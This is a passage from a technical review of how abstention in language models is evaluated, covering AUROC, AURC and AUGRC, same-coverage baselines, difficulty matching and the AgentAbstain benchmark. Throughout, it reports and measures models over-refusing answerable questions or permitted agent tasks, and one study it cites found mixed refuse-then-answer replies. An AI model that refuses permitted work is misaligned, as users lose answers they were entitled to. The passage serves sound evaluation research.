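To see why, we can pick two questions at random and set the threshold at the confidence of the second answer. AUGRC is the probability that the first answer is wrong but still accepted. Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and the first then has the higher confidence half the time, which gives the last term. The first is wrong and the second right with probability acc × (1 − acc), and in that case the wrong answer has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC. For the ten questions, AUGRC is 0.292 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.15.

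Traub and colleagues prefer AUGRC mainly because AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. In a ten-question test, moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.1, but moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. Either move lowers AUGRC by 0.01. Suppose a second model also gets six of the ten right, and ranks one wrong answer first, then the six right ones, then the other three wrong ones. Its AUROC is better than the first model's (0.75 versus 0.71), and so is its AUGRC, at 0.14, but its AURC is much worse, at 0.358.

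AURC can even give a better score to a model that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues found this on the image set CIFAR-10, where four very confident errors out of 446 decided the result. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Tests of factual questions have the same problem. When ParaRel's answer key marks mathematics wrong as Daniel Bernoulli's field, AURC most heavily penalizes a model that is rightly confident in that answer.

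Still, someone who plans to accept only a model's most confident answers has good reason to care about errors among them. The two models' curves cross, and Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that when this happens, either model may be better depending on where the user sets the threshold. A single area under each curve can't show how the comparison changes with the threshold.

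AUROC has a different weakness in that it can rise when a model gets worse. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy and changed its 300 least confident right answers, out of 10,000, to wrong ones. The altered classifier was no better at any threshold, but its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors all had low confidence. Abstention training could likewise raise AUROC merely by making a model forget the facts it was least confident about, so AUROC should always appear next to accuracy. Ding and colleagues recommend AURC for comparing different models. They also prove that when two models are equally accurate, one has the higher ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout.

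### Areas across domains

AURC and AUGRC both include accuracy, which makes them unsuitable for comparing an in-domain test with a harder out-of-domain one.

| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, random ranking | 60% | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Hard questions, good ranking | 35% | 0.8 | 0.257 |
| Hard questions, perfect ranking | 35% | 1 | 0.211 |

A model that ranks its answers well on the hard questions gets a worse AUGRC than one that ranks at random on the easy questions. Its AUGRC would still be worse even if it ranked its answers to the hard questions perfectly.

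Geifman and colleagues intended excess AURC to allow comparisons across problems. But a random ranking has an excess of −(1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*), where *r* is the error rate, so its score also depends on accuracy. It is 0.37 at 35% accuracy, 0.31 at 60% and only 0.05 at 95%, so a model that refuses at random would look almost perfect on a very easy test. Cattelan and Silva rescale the excess so that a random ranking always scores 1 and the best ranking 0. Traub and colleagues object that the rescaled score still gives confident errors too much weight.

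AUROC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, so it's the best of the four measures for comparing domains. But it does depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty and on how many subjects the test pools.

The measures can disagree even on the same questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) ranked the TriviaQA answers of several small models by the average log-probability of their words. The AUGRC values below follow from the published accuracy and AUROC.

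| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.174 | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.127 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.126 | 80.1% |

The base Llama model has the most informative confidence and the worst AUGRC. Gemma has the least informative confidence and, by a hair, the best AUGRC, because it knows more. At 50% coverage, the instruction-tuned Llama model is the most accurate. Each figure answers a different question:

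| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does confidence separate this model's right answers from its wrong ones? | AUROC, with accuracy beside it |
| Which model lets through fewer errors on this test, over all thresholds? | AUGRC |
| How often are accepted answers wrong, averaged over all coverages? | AURC |
| Which model is best at the coverage or error rate a user needs? | The curve at that point |
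| Did training improve the choice of what to refuse? | Accuracy of both models' selections at the same coverage |

### The same-coverage comparison

A model trained to refuse gives at least one point on the accuracy-coverage plot, and the confidence of the model without that training gives a whole curve. If the training taught the model something about its own knowledge in a new domain, as genuine transfer requires, the point should lie above the curve.

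1. Put the out-of-domain questions to the trained model and note which ones it answers.
2. Make the untrained model answer all of the same questions and record its confidence.
3. Withhold the untrained model's least confident answers until its coverage matches the trained model's.
4. Grade both selections by the untrained model's answers and compare the shares that are right.
5. Grade the trained model's own answers separately, to see how much accuracy it gained by answering better.

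Suppose the trained model answers five of the ten questions in the first table, and the untrained model got four of those five right. Selective accuracy is then 80%, 20 points higher than when answering everything. The untrained model's five most confident answers are also 80% right, so training has not improved the choice of which questions to answer. If the untrained model had got all five of the chosen questions right, the point would lie above its curve. If it had got only three right, the trained model would be choosing no better than chance.

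In the fourth step, both selections come from the same questions, with the same known share and the same coverage. The one with the higher accuracy must include more known questions and fewer unknown ones, so it also has a higher *J*. Neither harder questions nor a stricter threshold could produce that difference.

The baseline has to use the same questions because confidence is more informative in some domains than in others, even in models without abstention training. Cacioli measured the fraction of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that knowing the model's confidence removes. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fraction was 0.35 on sports questions and 0.14 on science and technology, which was the weakest domain for all four models in the study. An abstention-trained model could therefore do worse on science than on sports without any failure of transfer.

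The baseline also needs a good measure of confidence. In the TruthRL comparison, training beat the untrained model's answer probabilities but not its semantic entropy. Even answer probabilities can be hard to beat. After the replacement training on TriviaQA described earlier, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered about 68% of the known questions and 40% of the unknown ones. Cacioli's figures imply that the same model without that training, if it answers only the half of the questions where its answer probability is highest, answers 71% of the known questions and 21% of the unknown ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, prompts and grading, but the untrained model does better on both counts, even in the domain the training covered.

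### Training on the curve itself

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to improve AURC directly. Their method, RLSR, has the model state a confidence with each answer and ranks a batch of 1,536 answers by confidence. The higher an answer ranks, the larger its reward if right or its penalty if wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotPotQA with some of the evidence removed, then tested it on six datasets not used in training. For comparison, they also trained the same model with a reward for correct answers only.

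Averaged over the six datasets, 60.7% of the most confident quarter of RLSR's answers were right, compared with 57.4% for the untrained model when its answers were ranked by stated confidence. The AURC figures show that the gain was uneven. Lower AURC is better, and the untrained model's two out-of-domain values are averages of the published results for each dataset.

| Test sets | Untrained | Correctness reward | RLSR |
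|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain (2) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Out-of-domain, maths (2) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Out-of-domain, other (4) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Most of the out-of-domain gain came from the two maths sets, and some of it reflects better answers. On GSM8K, accuracy at 50% coverage rose from 74% to 88% with RLSR, but the correctness reward alone raised it to 79%. The maths gain also depended on batch size. When Luo and colleagues used 32 questions per batch instead of 48, in-domain AURC stayed at 0.44, but AURC on the maths sets rose from 0.30 to 0.49, which is worse than the untrained model.

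TriviaQA is better evidence of transfer. At 50% coverage, accuracy was 58.6% for the untrained model, 67.8% with RLSR and 57.8% with the correctness reward. AURC improved by at most 0.01 on the other three non-maths sets, and it got worse on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

The untrained model's stated confidence is a weak baseline, though. Luo and colleagues also measured confidence by how many of eight answers to the same question agreed. By that measure, the model trained only for correctness had an out-of-domain AURC of 0.38, better than the 0.41 that RLSR reached with stated confidence. RLSR needs only one answer per question instead of eight, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than agreement did for the other model. Luo and colleagues did not report out-of-domain agreement results for the untrained model, which would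 be the most useful comparison to add.

### Thresholds chosen in one domain and used in another

In the same-coverage comparison, the evaluator can adjust the untrained model's threshold to suit the new questions. A developer usually has to choose a threshold using familiar questions and then keep it. Replacement training similarly fixes a threshold using the training subjects and builds it into the model.

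In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied such a threshold using BERT, an early language model that picked out answers from a supplied passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other datasets. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

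The model's confidence was lower on the other datasets, but not by enough to match its drop in accuracy. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. A developer who wanted 80% accuracy and looked only at SQuAD would see no need for a confidence threshold. Without one, the model would answer every question on the mixed test and get about 60% right, based on the average of the published accuracies.

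Kamath and colleagues then trained a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its inputs were the model's five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus one of the five other datasets, never the one used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 pairings.

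| Basis for refusing | AURC × 100 | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and one other dataset | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible ranking | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Practice on one unfamiliar dataset therefore helped with another. It helped most when the two were similar, as with TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from the web. But when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from other datasets, the calibrator was hardly better than the answer probability. Its advantage on the mixed test must have come mostly from lowering confidence on unfamiliar datasets as a whole. Passage length was one of its most useful inputs, probably in part because it differs so much between datasets. The calibrator mainly learned a stricter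 threshold for unfamiliar domains, which is useful but doesn't improve discrimination within them.

Averaging the answer probability over 30 runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time, was again a strong alternative to the calibrator. It gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the calibrator did.

Kamath and colleagues read the coverage figures in the table off the mixed test's curve, as the highest coverage at which accuracy was still 80%, so the figures don't test a threshold chosen in advance. To test one directly, an evaluator would set the threshold on in-domain questions and report the coverage and accuracy it gives out-of-domain. The evaluator would then compare that accuracy with the target, and that coverage with the highest coverage on the out-of-domain curve at the target accuracy. If the fixed threshold misses the target but the curve is still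 good, the model can still rank its answers and only the threshold has failed to transfer.

Luo and colleagues' medical test comes close to this. They took models trained on HotPotQA and aimed for 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. But they chose each threshold on 1,272 MedQA questions and applied it to another 1,273, so they didn't test any threshold outside the domain where they chose it. RLSR reached 78.9% accuracy on the second set, while another method, which trains for well-calibrated confidence, fell short at 72.2%. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how well the two methods generalise.

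### Intervals for small test sets

That difference depends on very few answers. RLSR answered 38 questions (3.0% coverage) and got 30 right, while the other method answered 18 (1.4% coverage) and got 13 right. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals for accuracy are 64% to 89% for RLSR and 49% to 88% for the other method. Both include the 75% target, so the test can't show that one method met it and the other didn't.

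The bootstrap is the usual way to calculate confidence intervals for areas and same-coverage comparisons. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size at random from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When comparing two models, the evaluator should score both on the same questions in each draw. This pairing removes variation caused by some draws being harder than others. In a same-coverage comparison, the evaluator also has to match the coverage again in each draw.

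Kamath and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 1,000 draws to compare training their calibrator on extra data with adding the same data to the question-answering model's training. The calibrator's AURC was 1.1 points lower on the table's scale, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.69, so 8,000 test questions can be enough to detect even a small difference.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that the usual estimates of AURC are biased in general, though the bias disappears as the test set grows. A bootstrap doesn't correct this bias. In the ten-question example, for instance, the best possible AURC is 0.113, while the large-sample formula gives 0.094. AURC values from test sets of very different sizes are therefore not quite comparable, even at the same accuracy.

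The interval also does not cover grading errors. Cacioli's first grading program often marked a right answer wrong if it appeared inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models most. After a correction, the AUROC of Mistral-7B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions fell from 0.855 to 0.792, a drop several times larger than sampling error could explain.

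## Which questions count as known and which replies count as refusals

*H* and *F* depend on whether each question is labeled as known to the model and whether each reply is labeled as a refusal. Different labeling choices can make blanket refusal look like discrimination, or the reverse.

### Whose knowledge counts

So far, "known" has mostly meant that the model got the question right before abstention training. But training changes what a model can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* measures this with "rehearsal training", a short round of fine-tuning on about 1,000 questions that the model already gets right with near certainty. Llama 3 initially gave the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 of 14,042 MMLU questions. After rehearsal training, that probability was higher on 69% of those 5,175 questions.

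A rise in the right option's probability doesn't necessarily mean the model now answers correctly, though. The published counts imply that this probability rose on only 13% of the questions where it started at 0.5 or above. A model that had merely become less sure of its choices would show much the same pattern, because right options would gain probability where it had rejected them and lose probability where it had chosen them. On TriviaQA, where correctness means the share of ten sampled answers that are right, only 12% of the questions that started below 0.5 improved. So the old labels do go out of date, but probably for far fewer than 69% of the questions.

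Fine-tuning can also make a model miss questions it used to answer correctly, which affects how to read the Natural Questions result. Llama 3's refusals there looked random because its selective accuracy after refusal training, 40.2%, matched the untrained model's accuracy on all the questions. Another control in the paper was the same model trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with no refusals among the answers. On Natural Questions, with a prompt that allowed refusal, this control answered 21.0% correctly and 48.5% incorrectly and refused the rest, for a selective accuracy of 30.2%.

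The untrained model refused almost exactly as often under that prompt, but 44.6% of its answers were right. Ordinary training on TriviaQA therefore seems to have made Llama 3 much worse at answering Natural Questions. If refusal training had a similar effect, the refusal-trained model would get well under 40% right when made to answer every question, and its 40.2% would show some skill in choosing what to answer.

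The table gives the refusal-trained model's results under three assumptions about how many questions it would get right if it had to answer them all.

| Assumed accuracy on all questions | *H* | *F* | *J* | Implied accuracy on refused questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.3%, the untrained model's accuracy | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 40% |
| 30.2%, the control's selective accuracy | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 23% |
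| 21.0%, the control's accuracy if all its refusals were on unknown questions | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 7% |

The control is an imperfect match for the refusal training. Its training included many questions that Llama 3 couldn't answer, and Kang and colleagues showed that training on such questions teaches a model to guess. In the refusal training, only 2,000 of the 10,000 examples had answers, and the model had already got those questions right, so refusal training may have done less damage. The grading may also exaggerate the damage. A reply counts as right if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it, which favours long replies, and training on short answers probably made the replies shorter.

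Another result in the paper suggests that refusal training does damage answers. One version trained the model to keep its most consistent answers and refuse the questions it answered least consistently. Llama 3 then answered 64% of Natural Questions and got only 34.9% of those right, less than the untrained model's accuracy on the whole set. If the questions the untrained model answered correctly count as known, *J* would be −0.14, meaning that the trained model refused known questions more often than unknown ones. More likely, it had lost some of the answers. The standard version's refusals on Natural Questions were therefore probably at least partly informed, but they would have been compensating for damage from the training itself.

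A forced-answer test would decide between the two readings. The evaluator notes which of the 3,610 questions the refusal-trained model refuses, then makes it answer them. Its refusals were random if it gets about 40% of them right, and informed if it gets 23% or fewer right. The test is large enough that sampling error in the gap would be only about three points. To check whether forcing makes answers worse, the evaluator can use the same method on the questions the model was willing to answer and see whether its accuracy drops.

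The untrained model's answers are the better reference for measuring what the model lost in training, and the trained model's forced answers are better for judging whether its refusals fit what it can do now. A model that has forgotten an answer is right to refuse, even though forgetting it was a loss. Transfer of abstention concerns refusals, so evaluators should compute *J* from the trained model's forced answers and report it with the number of right answers lost. If training has changed many answers, a same-coverage comparison should also measure how well each model chooses which of its own answers to give.

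Some scoring schemes don't allow for changed answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) bases its scores on a table of outcomes in which a question the original model got wrong can lead only to another wrong answer or a refusal, not to a right answer.

### Known from memory or from a supplied text

When a system can look things up, a "known" question could be one the model answers correctly or one it has the information to answer. An and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model trained with their method, GeoDe, on questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. One version refused 35% of the questions. They counted a question as unknown if the original model failed to answer it correctly, and their scores imply that a little over half of the refusals were on such questions. If "unknown" meant that the passage lacked the answer, all of the refusals would be mistakes.

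Instructions can also change whether a refusal is correct. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the wiki for the video game Minecraft, with 700 questions that the wiki could answer on 31 March 2025 and 300 about features it documented only later. In one experiment, they gave models a single retrieved passage per question and told them to use only that passage. The models refused 33% to 78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5% to 19% when they could also use their own knowledge. For more than half of these questions, the retrieved passage wasn't the one the question came from, so many of the extra refusals were correct under the passage-only instruction but would count as over-refusals if the models could also use their own knowledge.

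### Lucky guesses

A simple formula estimates how many right answers on a four-option exam are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/4

which gives

*s* = (4*a* − 1)/3

Llama 2 got 45.6% of the MMLU questions right before training. By this formula, it got only 27.5% right without guessing, so 40% of its "known" questions were lucky guesses.

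Lucky guesses lower *J* because the model cannot tell them from unlucky ones. An ideal model would answer everything it knows and refuse whenever it would have to guess. Its *F* would be zero, but its *H* would be only *s*/*a*, because refusing a question it would have guessed correctly counts as over-refusal.

| Model and exam | Accuracy | Known after correction | *J* of an ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
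| Llama 2, MMLU | 45.6% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2, ARC-Challenge | 53.9% | 38.5% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 66.8% | 55.7% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | 80.6% | 74.1% | 0.92 |

Dividing a measured *J* by the value in the last column corrects for guessing. After standard refusal training, Llama 3's *J* was 0.31 on MMLU and 0.15 on ARC-Challenge. The corrected values are 0.37 and 0.16, so guessing had hidden a little of the drop. When the out-of-domain exam is harder, guessing instead makes the drop look larger than it is. A model with a corrected *J* of 0.5 would have a measured *J* of 0.46 on an exam where it gets 80% right, but only 0.25 on one where it gets 40% right. The difference could look like a failure to transfer even though the model separates what it knows from what it doesn't equally well on both exams.

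The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. Often it can rule out an option or two, and then it guesses right more than a quarter of the time. An evaluator can get more direct evidence by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. A model that picks at random has a 1 in 256 chance of being right four times out of four. If the order stayed the same, a model that always picks B when unsure would be right every time on a quarter of the questions.

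### Partly known questions

Open questions rarely allow lucky guesses of this kind, but models answer many of them correctly only some of the time. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a single attempt will label that question "known" half the time. Cheng and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires ten right answers out of ten, removes nearly all of these cases. But it also rejects about two-thirds of the questions that the model gets right 90% of the time. If the rejected questions count as unknown, a model that sensibly answers them will have a higher *F*.

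Partly known questions also make poor training examples. An and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would answer a question correctly, then sorted questions by their distance from the probe's boundary between "known" and "unknown". Among the tenth nearest the boundary, the AUROC was below 0.6, little better than chance. When they trained Qwen3-8B to abstain using only the nearest quarter, its combined score on TriviaQA was 73.2, compared with 77.6 for the farthest quarter. Using only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none gave 76.2, and unfiltered R-Tuning gave 75.0. The gains are modest, and the test labels still came from one answer per question, so the scores themselves relied on some uncertain labels.

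It is better to keep partly known questions in a test, because dropping them leaves only very easy and very hard ones, which inflates *J*. The evaluator can divide each partly known question between the known and unknown groups. A question that the reference model gets right in seven attempts out of ten counts as 0.7 of a known question and 0.3 of an unknown one. The evaluator then calculates *H* and *F* from these weights. This reduces the noise from single attempts without changing which questions the test includes.

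### Finding the refusals

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for set phrases. An and colleagues count any reply containing "I don't know" as an abstention. The grading program in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* searches for a list of refusal phrases before it looks for an answer. A reply such as "I don't know for certain, but I think it was Paris" would probably count as a refusal even if Paris were right.

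Counting abstentions by matching the phrase "I don't know" favours models trained to use it. On FalseQA, whose questions contradict common sense, An and colleagues report that Llama 3 abstained on 49.8% of the questions when prompted to abstain if unsure, and on 91.8% after R-Tuning. But a good reply to a question about why mice can catch cats is that they generally can't, and phrase matching counts that reply as a failure to abstain. Some of the 42-point gap may therefore be a difference in wording.

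A second language model can instead judge what a reply means. Thakur and colleagues used one to sort replies into abstentions, answers and denials that the thing in the question exists. On 70 replies that three people also labelled, the judge agreed with the majority 96% of the time. The people agreed less with each other, with an average kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two other judge models gave the same label as the first on 93% and 87% of a larger sample. Most disagreements among the judge models were over replies that first declined to answer and then denied that the thing existed.

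Even with a perfect judge, one reply is weak evidence that a model tends to refuse, just as one right answer is weak evidence that it knows the subject. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three multimodal models 900 questions that the accompanying images couldn't answer. Moving an instruction about refusals from before the question to after it changed between 14% and 24% of the replies from an answer to a refusal or the reverse. In one case 15% of the replies changed, but the overall refusal rate moved by less than a percentage point because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. The labels that *H* and *F* depend on can therefore change even when the overall rate barely does.

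### Replies that refuse and answer at once

Suresh and colleagues also recorded which replies contained both a refusal and a real attempt at an answer. These mixed replies were rare before training. When instructed to refuse if the image gave too little evidence, the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, refused 40.9% of the questions, and 1% of its replies were mixed. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused 99.7%, but 30.8% of its replies were mixed.

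The trained model's 99.7% refusal rate includes almost all of its 277 mixed replies, because the judge labelled only three of the model's 900 replies as attempted answers. Yet the study's definition of an attempted answer includes replies that also contain refusal language. If every mixed reply counted as an answer, the refusal rate would be 69%, and training would have raised it by 28 or 29 points instead of 59.

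Suresh and colleagues confirmed that their conclusions held without the mixed replies, with an increase of 62 points. But they excluded these replies by removing the questions that drew them from the comparison, which hides the cases where the trained model went on to answer.

When a reply commits to an answer, the evaluator should usually grade that answer, because the user will read it. Under this rule, mixed replies to unknown questions raise *F* and those to known questions raise *H*, so *J* could move either way. Suresh and colleagues' main test has no answerable questions, so it shows only the effect on *F*, which rises from almost zero to 0.31 for the trained InternVL3-2B.

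### Replies that deny the premise

One of the Minecraft questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the item was added to the game after the cut-off date, so the models' sources didn't cover it. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points.

Thakur and colleagues' strict rule counts a reply as an abstention only if the model admits that it lacks the information. The rule excludes replies that deny something exists because, they argue, a model can't conclude this just from its sources not mentioning it. They also recalculated their results under a lenient rule that counts these denials as abstentions. Both sets of results show the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained.

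| Models and setting | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no retrieval | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| Average, one round of retrieval | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Average, up to three rounds | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Command A, one round | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 models, one round | 35.1% | 73.9% |

Command A abstained twice as often as the Qwen3.5 models under the strict rule and slightly less often under the lenient one. Without retrieval, letting a model reason before it replied lowered the abstention rate by 14 points on average under the strict rule but raised it by 2 under the lenient one. Over half of the abstentions lost under the strict rule had become denials. Newer models abstained more often than older ones under the lenient rule, but not significantly more or less often under the strict one.

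The lenient rule comes closer to measuring whether a model notices that something is unfamiliar. The strict rule also requires the model to draw the right conclusion, which matters to anyone relying on the reply because a false claim that an item doesn't exist is still an error. The difference between the two rates is informative in a study of transfer, because abstention training could teach a model to replace "there is no such item" with "I don't know". That would raise the strict rate even if the model noticed no more unfamiliar items. Out-of-domain tests are especially vulnerable to this effect because they contain more unfamiliar names.

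An evaluator has to apply the same rule to known and unknown questions. Thakur and colleagues count a denial on an answerable question as a wrong answer, which fits their strict rule. Under the lenient rule, such a denial should count as a refusal and lower *H*. If denials counted as refusals on unknown questions but as attempts on known ones, a model that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score, with an *H* of 1 and an *F* of 0. Publishing separate counts of answers, admissions of ignorance, denials and mixed replies for known and unknown questions would let readers apply either rule.

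## Matched-difficulty sets and paired questions

Careful labels don't help much if one test set is harder than the other. An evaluator can correct for this afterwards by comparing only questions that are about equally hard, or can write the questions in pairs that differ in a single element, so that their difficulty can't differ much.

### Matching by difficulty

Subjects often differ in difficulty. Muhamed and colleagues ranked the subjects in one RefusalBench test by how badly models did on average. Difficulty scores ranged from 0.528 for law and government to 0.634 for business and industry.

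A matched comparison has five steps.

1. Make the untrained model answer every question in both sets many times, say 20, and record the share of right answers for each question.
2. Sort both sets into the same bands, such as questions it gets right more than 80% of the time, 20% to 80% of the time, and less than 20% of the time.
3. Put the questions to the abstention-trained model and calculate its refusal rate in each band, separately for each set.
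4. Average the out-of-domain rates, weighting each band by its share of the in-domain set. Alternatively, draw a smaller out-of-domain set with the in-domain mix of bands.
5. Compare the overall rates, then compare the bands one at a time.

The first step has precedents in abstention research, including Cheng and colleagues' use of ten attempts per question. The other steps are standard statistical methods, but together they are not an established protocol for testing abstention. Demographers call the fourth step direct standardisation.

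In an invented example, a model receives abstention training on history questions, and the evaluator then tests it on 1,000 questions each from history, chemistry and law.

| Untrained model's share of right answers | History: questions, refused | Chemistry: questions, refused | Law: questions, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (easy) | 500, 10% | 200, 10% | 400, 30% |
| 20% to 80% (middling) | 300, 40% | 300, 40% | 300, 60% |
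| Under 20% (hard) | 200, 80% | 500, 80% | 300, 80% |
| All questions | 33% refused | 54% refused | 54% refused |
| All questions, history mix | 33% refused | 33% refused | 49% refused |

The raw refusal rate rises by 21 points in both new subjects. In chemistry, the rise disappears after matching because the model refuses equally hard questions at the same rate in chemistry and the original subject. The model still distinguishes easy chemistry questions from hard ones, refusing 10% of the former and 80% of the latter. A model that refused 33% of questions regardless of difficulty would also show no rise after matching, so the evaluator needs to check the refusal rate in each difficulty band. Attributing the increase in refusals with difficulty to the training still requires a comparison with the untrained model at the same coverage.

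In law, 16 of the 21 points remain, and all the extra refusals fall on easy and medium questions. Suppose the untrained model gets 90%, 50% and 10% of its attempts right in the three bands, and refusals within each band are unrelated to whether its answers are right. After matching, *J* is then 0.35 in history and 0.27 in law.

Reweighting wastes less data than drawing a smaller set. Chemistry has only 200 easy questions, so a drawn set that is half easy can have at most 400 questions. Reweighting keeps all 1,000, counting each easy question 2.5 times and each hard one 0.4 times. The standard error of the matched refusal rate is 1.4 points with reweighting and 1.9 with the drawn set. With reweighting, the 95% interval for the difference from history extends just under four points on either side of the estimate. A drawn set is easier to share, though, and works with any score.

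### Where matching goes wrong

A single attempt at a question is a poor measure of its difficulty. *AgentAbstain* ran two models three times on the same tasks. GPT-5.5's result changed between runs on 10% of the tasks it should have carried out and 16% of those it should have refused. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 23% and 37%. Their overall scores moved by little more than three points, so a model's average can stay nearly the same even when its results on individual questions change.

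Noise in the difficulty estimates means that matching only partly corrects for the difference in difficulty between domains. Suppose the untrained model has either a 90% or a 50% chance of getting each question right, and the 90% questions make up four fifths of the in-domain set but one fifth of the out-of-domain set. If "easy" means at least four right answers out of five, the 50% questions make up 5% of the in-domain easy band and 45% of the out-of-domain one. The trained model would have good reason to refuse more questions in the out-of-domain band, but the comparison would make this look like over-refusal. With 20 attempts and a cutoff of 16, the 50% questions make up only 2% of the out-of-domain band. The evaluator can check for this problem by having the untrained model answer all the questions again after sorting. Within each band, its new accuracy should be about the same in both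 domains.

Some bands may also have too few questions for a precise estimate. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, included ten unanswerable questions per run. One system refused all ten, but the 95% interval for its refusal rate ran from 72% to 100%. If a difficult new subject has only eight easy questions and is matched to a set where half the questions are easy, those eight account for half the result. If it has none, the evaluator can compare only the bands that both sets contain. Wider bands hold more questions, but difficulty within a band can differ more between the two sets.

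The difficulty scores also need to come from the untrained model. Suppose training lowers a model's confidence on every question in a new subject, so that it reports 40% where it used to report 90%. If the evaluator sorts questions by the trained model's confidence, easy questions from the new subject end up in the same band as hard ones from the old subject. The model refuses both at the same rate, so the results don't show its over-refusal. For this reason, statisticians avoid adjusting for anything the treatment has changed.

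The evaluator can also match questions on the accuracy of the trained model's forced answers. If the extra refusals disappear with this matching but remain when matching on the untrained model's accuracy, the trained model is probably refusing questions that training made it worse at answering.

Question sets that are equally hard to answer may still differ in how hard they are to refuse correctly. In Muhamed and colleagues' test, business and industry was the hardest subject for answering, but science was the hardest for refusing.

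### Pairs that differ in one element

Paired questions avoid most of these problems because the questions in each pair share a subject, a format and most of their content. *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents, set in 42 simulated environments with tools for jobs such as sending email or booking travel. The agent can carry out one task in each pair as asked. The other differs by one change to the request, the data or the tools, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification.

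There are eight kinds of change. Five are detectable before the agent uses any tools:

- a missing detail, such as which patient's record to send
- an ambiguous request
- contradictory requirements
- a high-stakes action with no sign that the user has considered the consequences
- a lack of suitable tools

The other three emerge during the work, when an essential tool fails, sources conflict or the agent discovers a new risk.

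A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, if the task has one, and a language model judges whether the agent's final reply amounts to a refusal. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always refuses scores 0, as does one that always acts. An agent that acts with probability *a* regardless of the task handles both tasks correctly with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%.

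The benchmark tested 17 models in the first half of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. The scores have margins of about 5.5 points, so even GPT-4o did better than random refusal could. Models often failed pairs even though they could do the underlying task. In 16 pairs, at least 16 of the 17 models completed the task they should have done, but at most one correctly refused its counterpart.

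Gemini and Claude reached the same score, but Gemini passed more of the tasks it should have carried out (90.5% against 76.5%) and Claude passed more of those it should have refused (79.0% against 65.4%). The signal-detection results also show this difference. *AgentAbstain* treats refusing as the response, which reverses the sign of *c*, so the table restores the earlier convention, in which a negative *c* means a model is ready to act.

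| Models | *d′* | *c* | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 1.27 → 1.32 | −0.49 → −0.76 | 41.4% → 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 1.37 → 1.78 | −0.13 → −0.47 | 48.7% → 52.5% |
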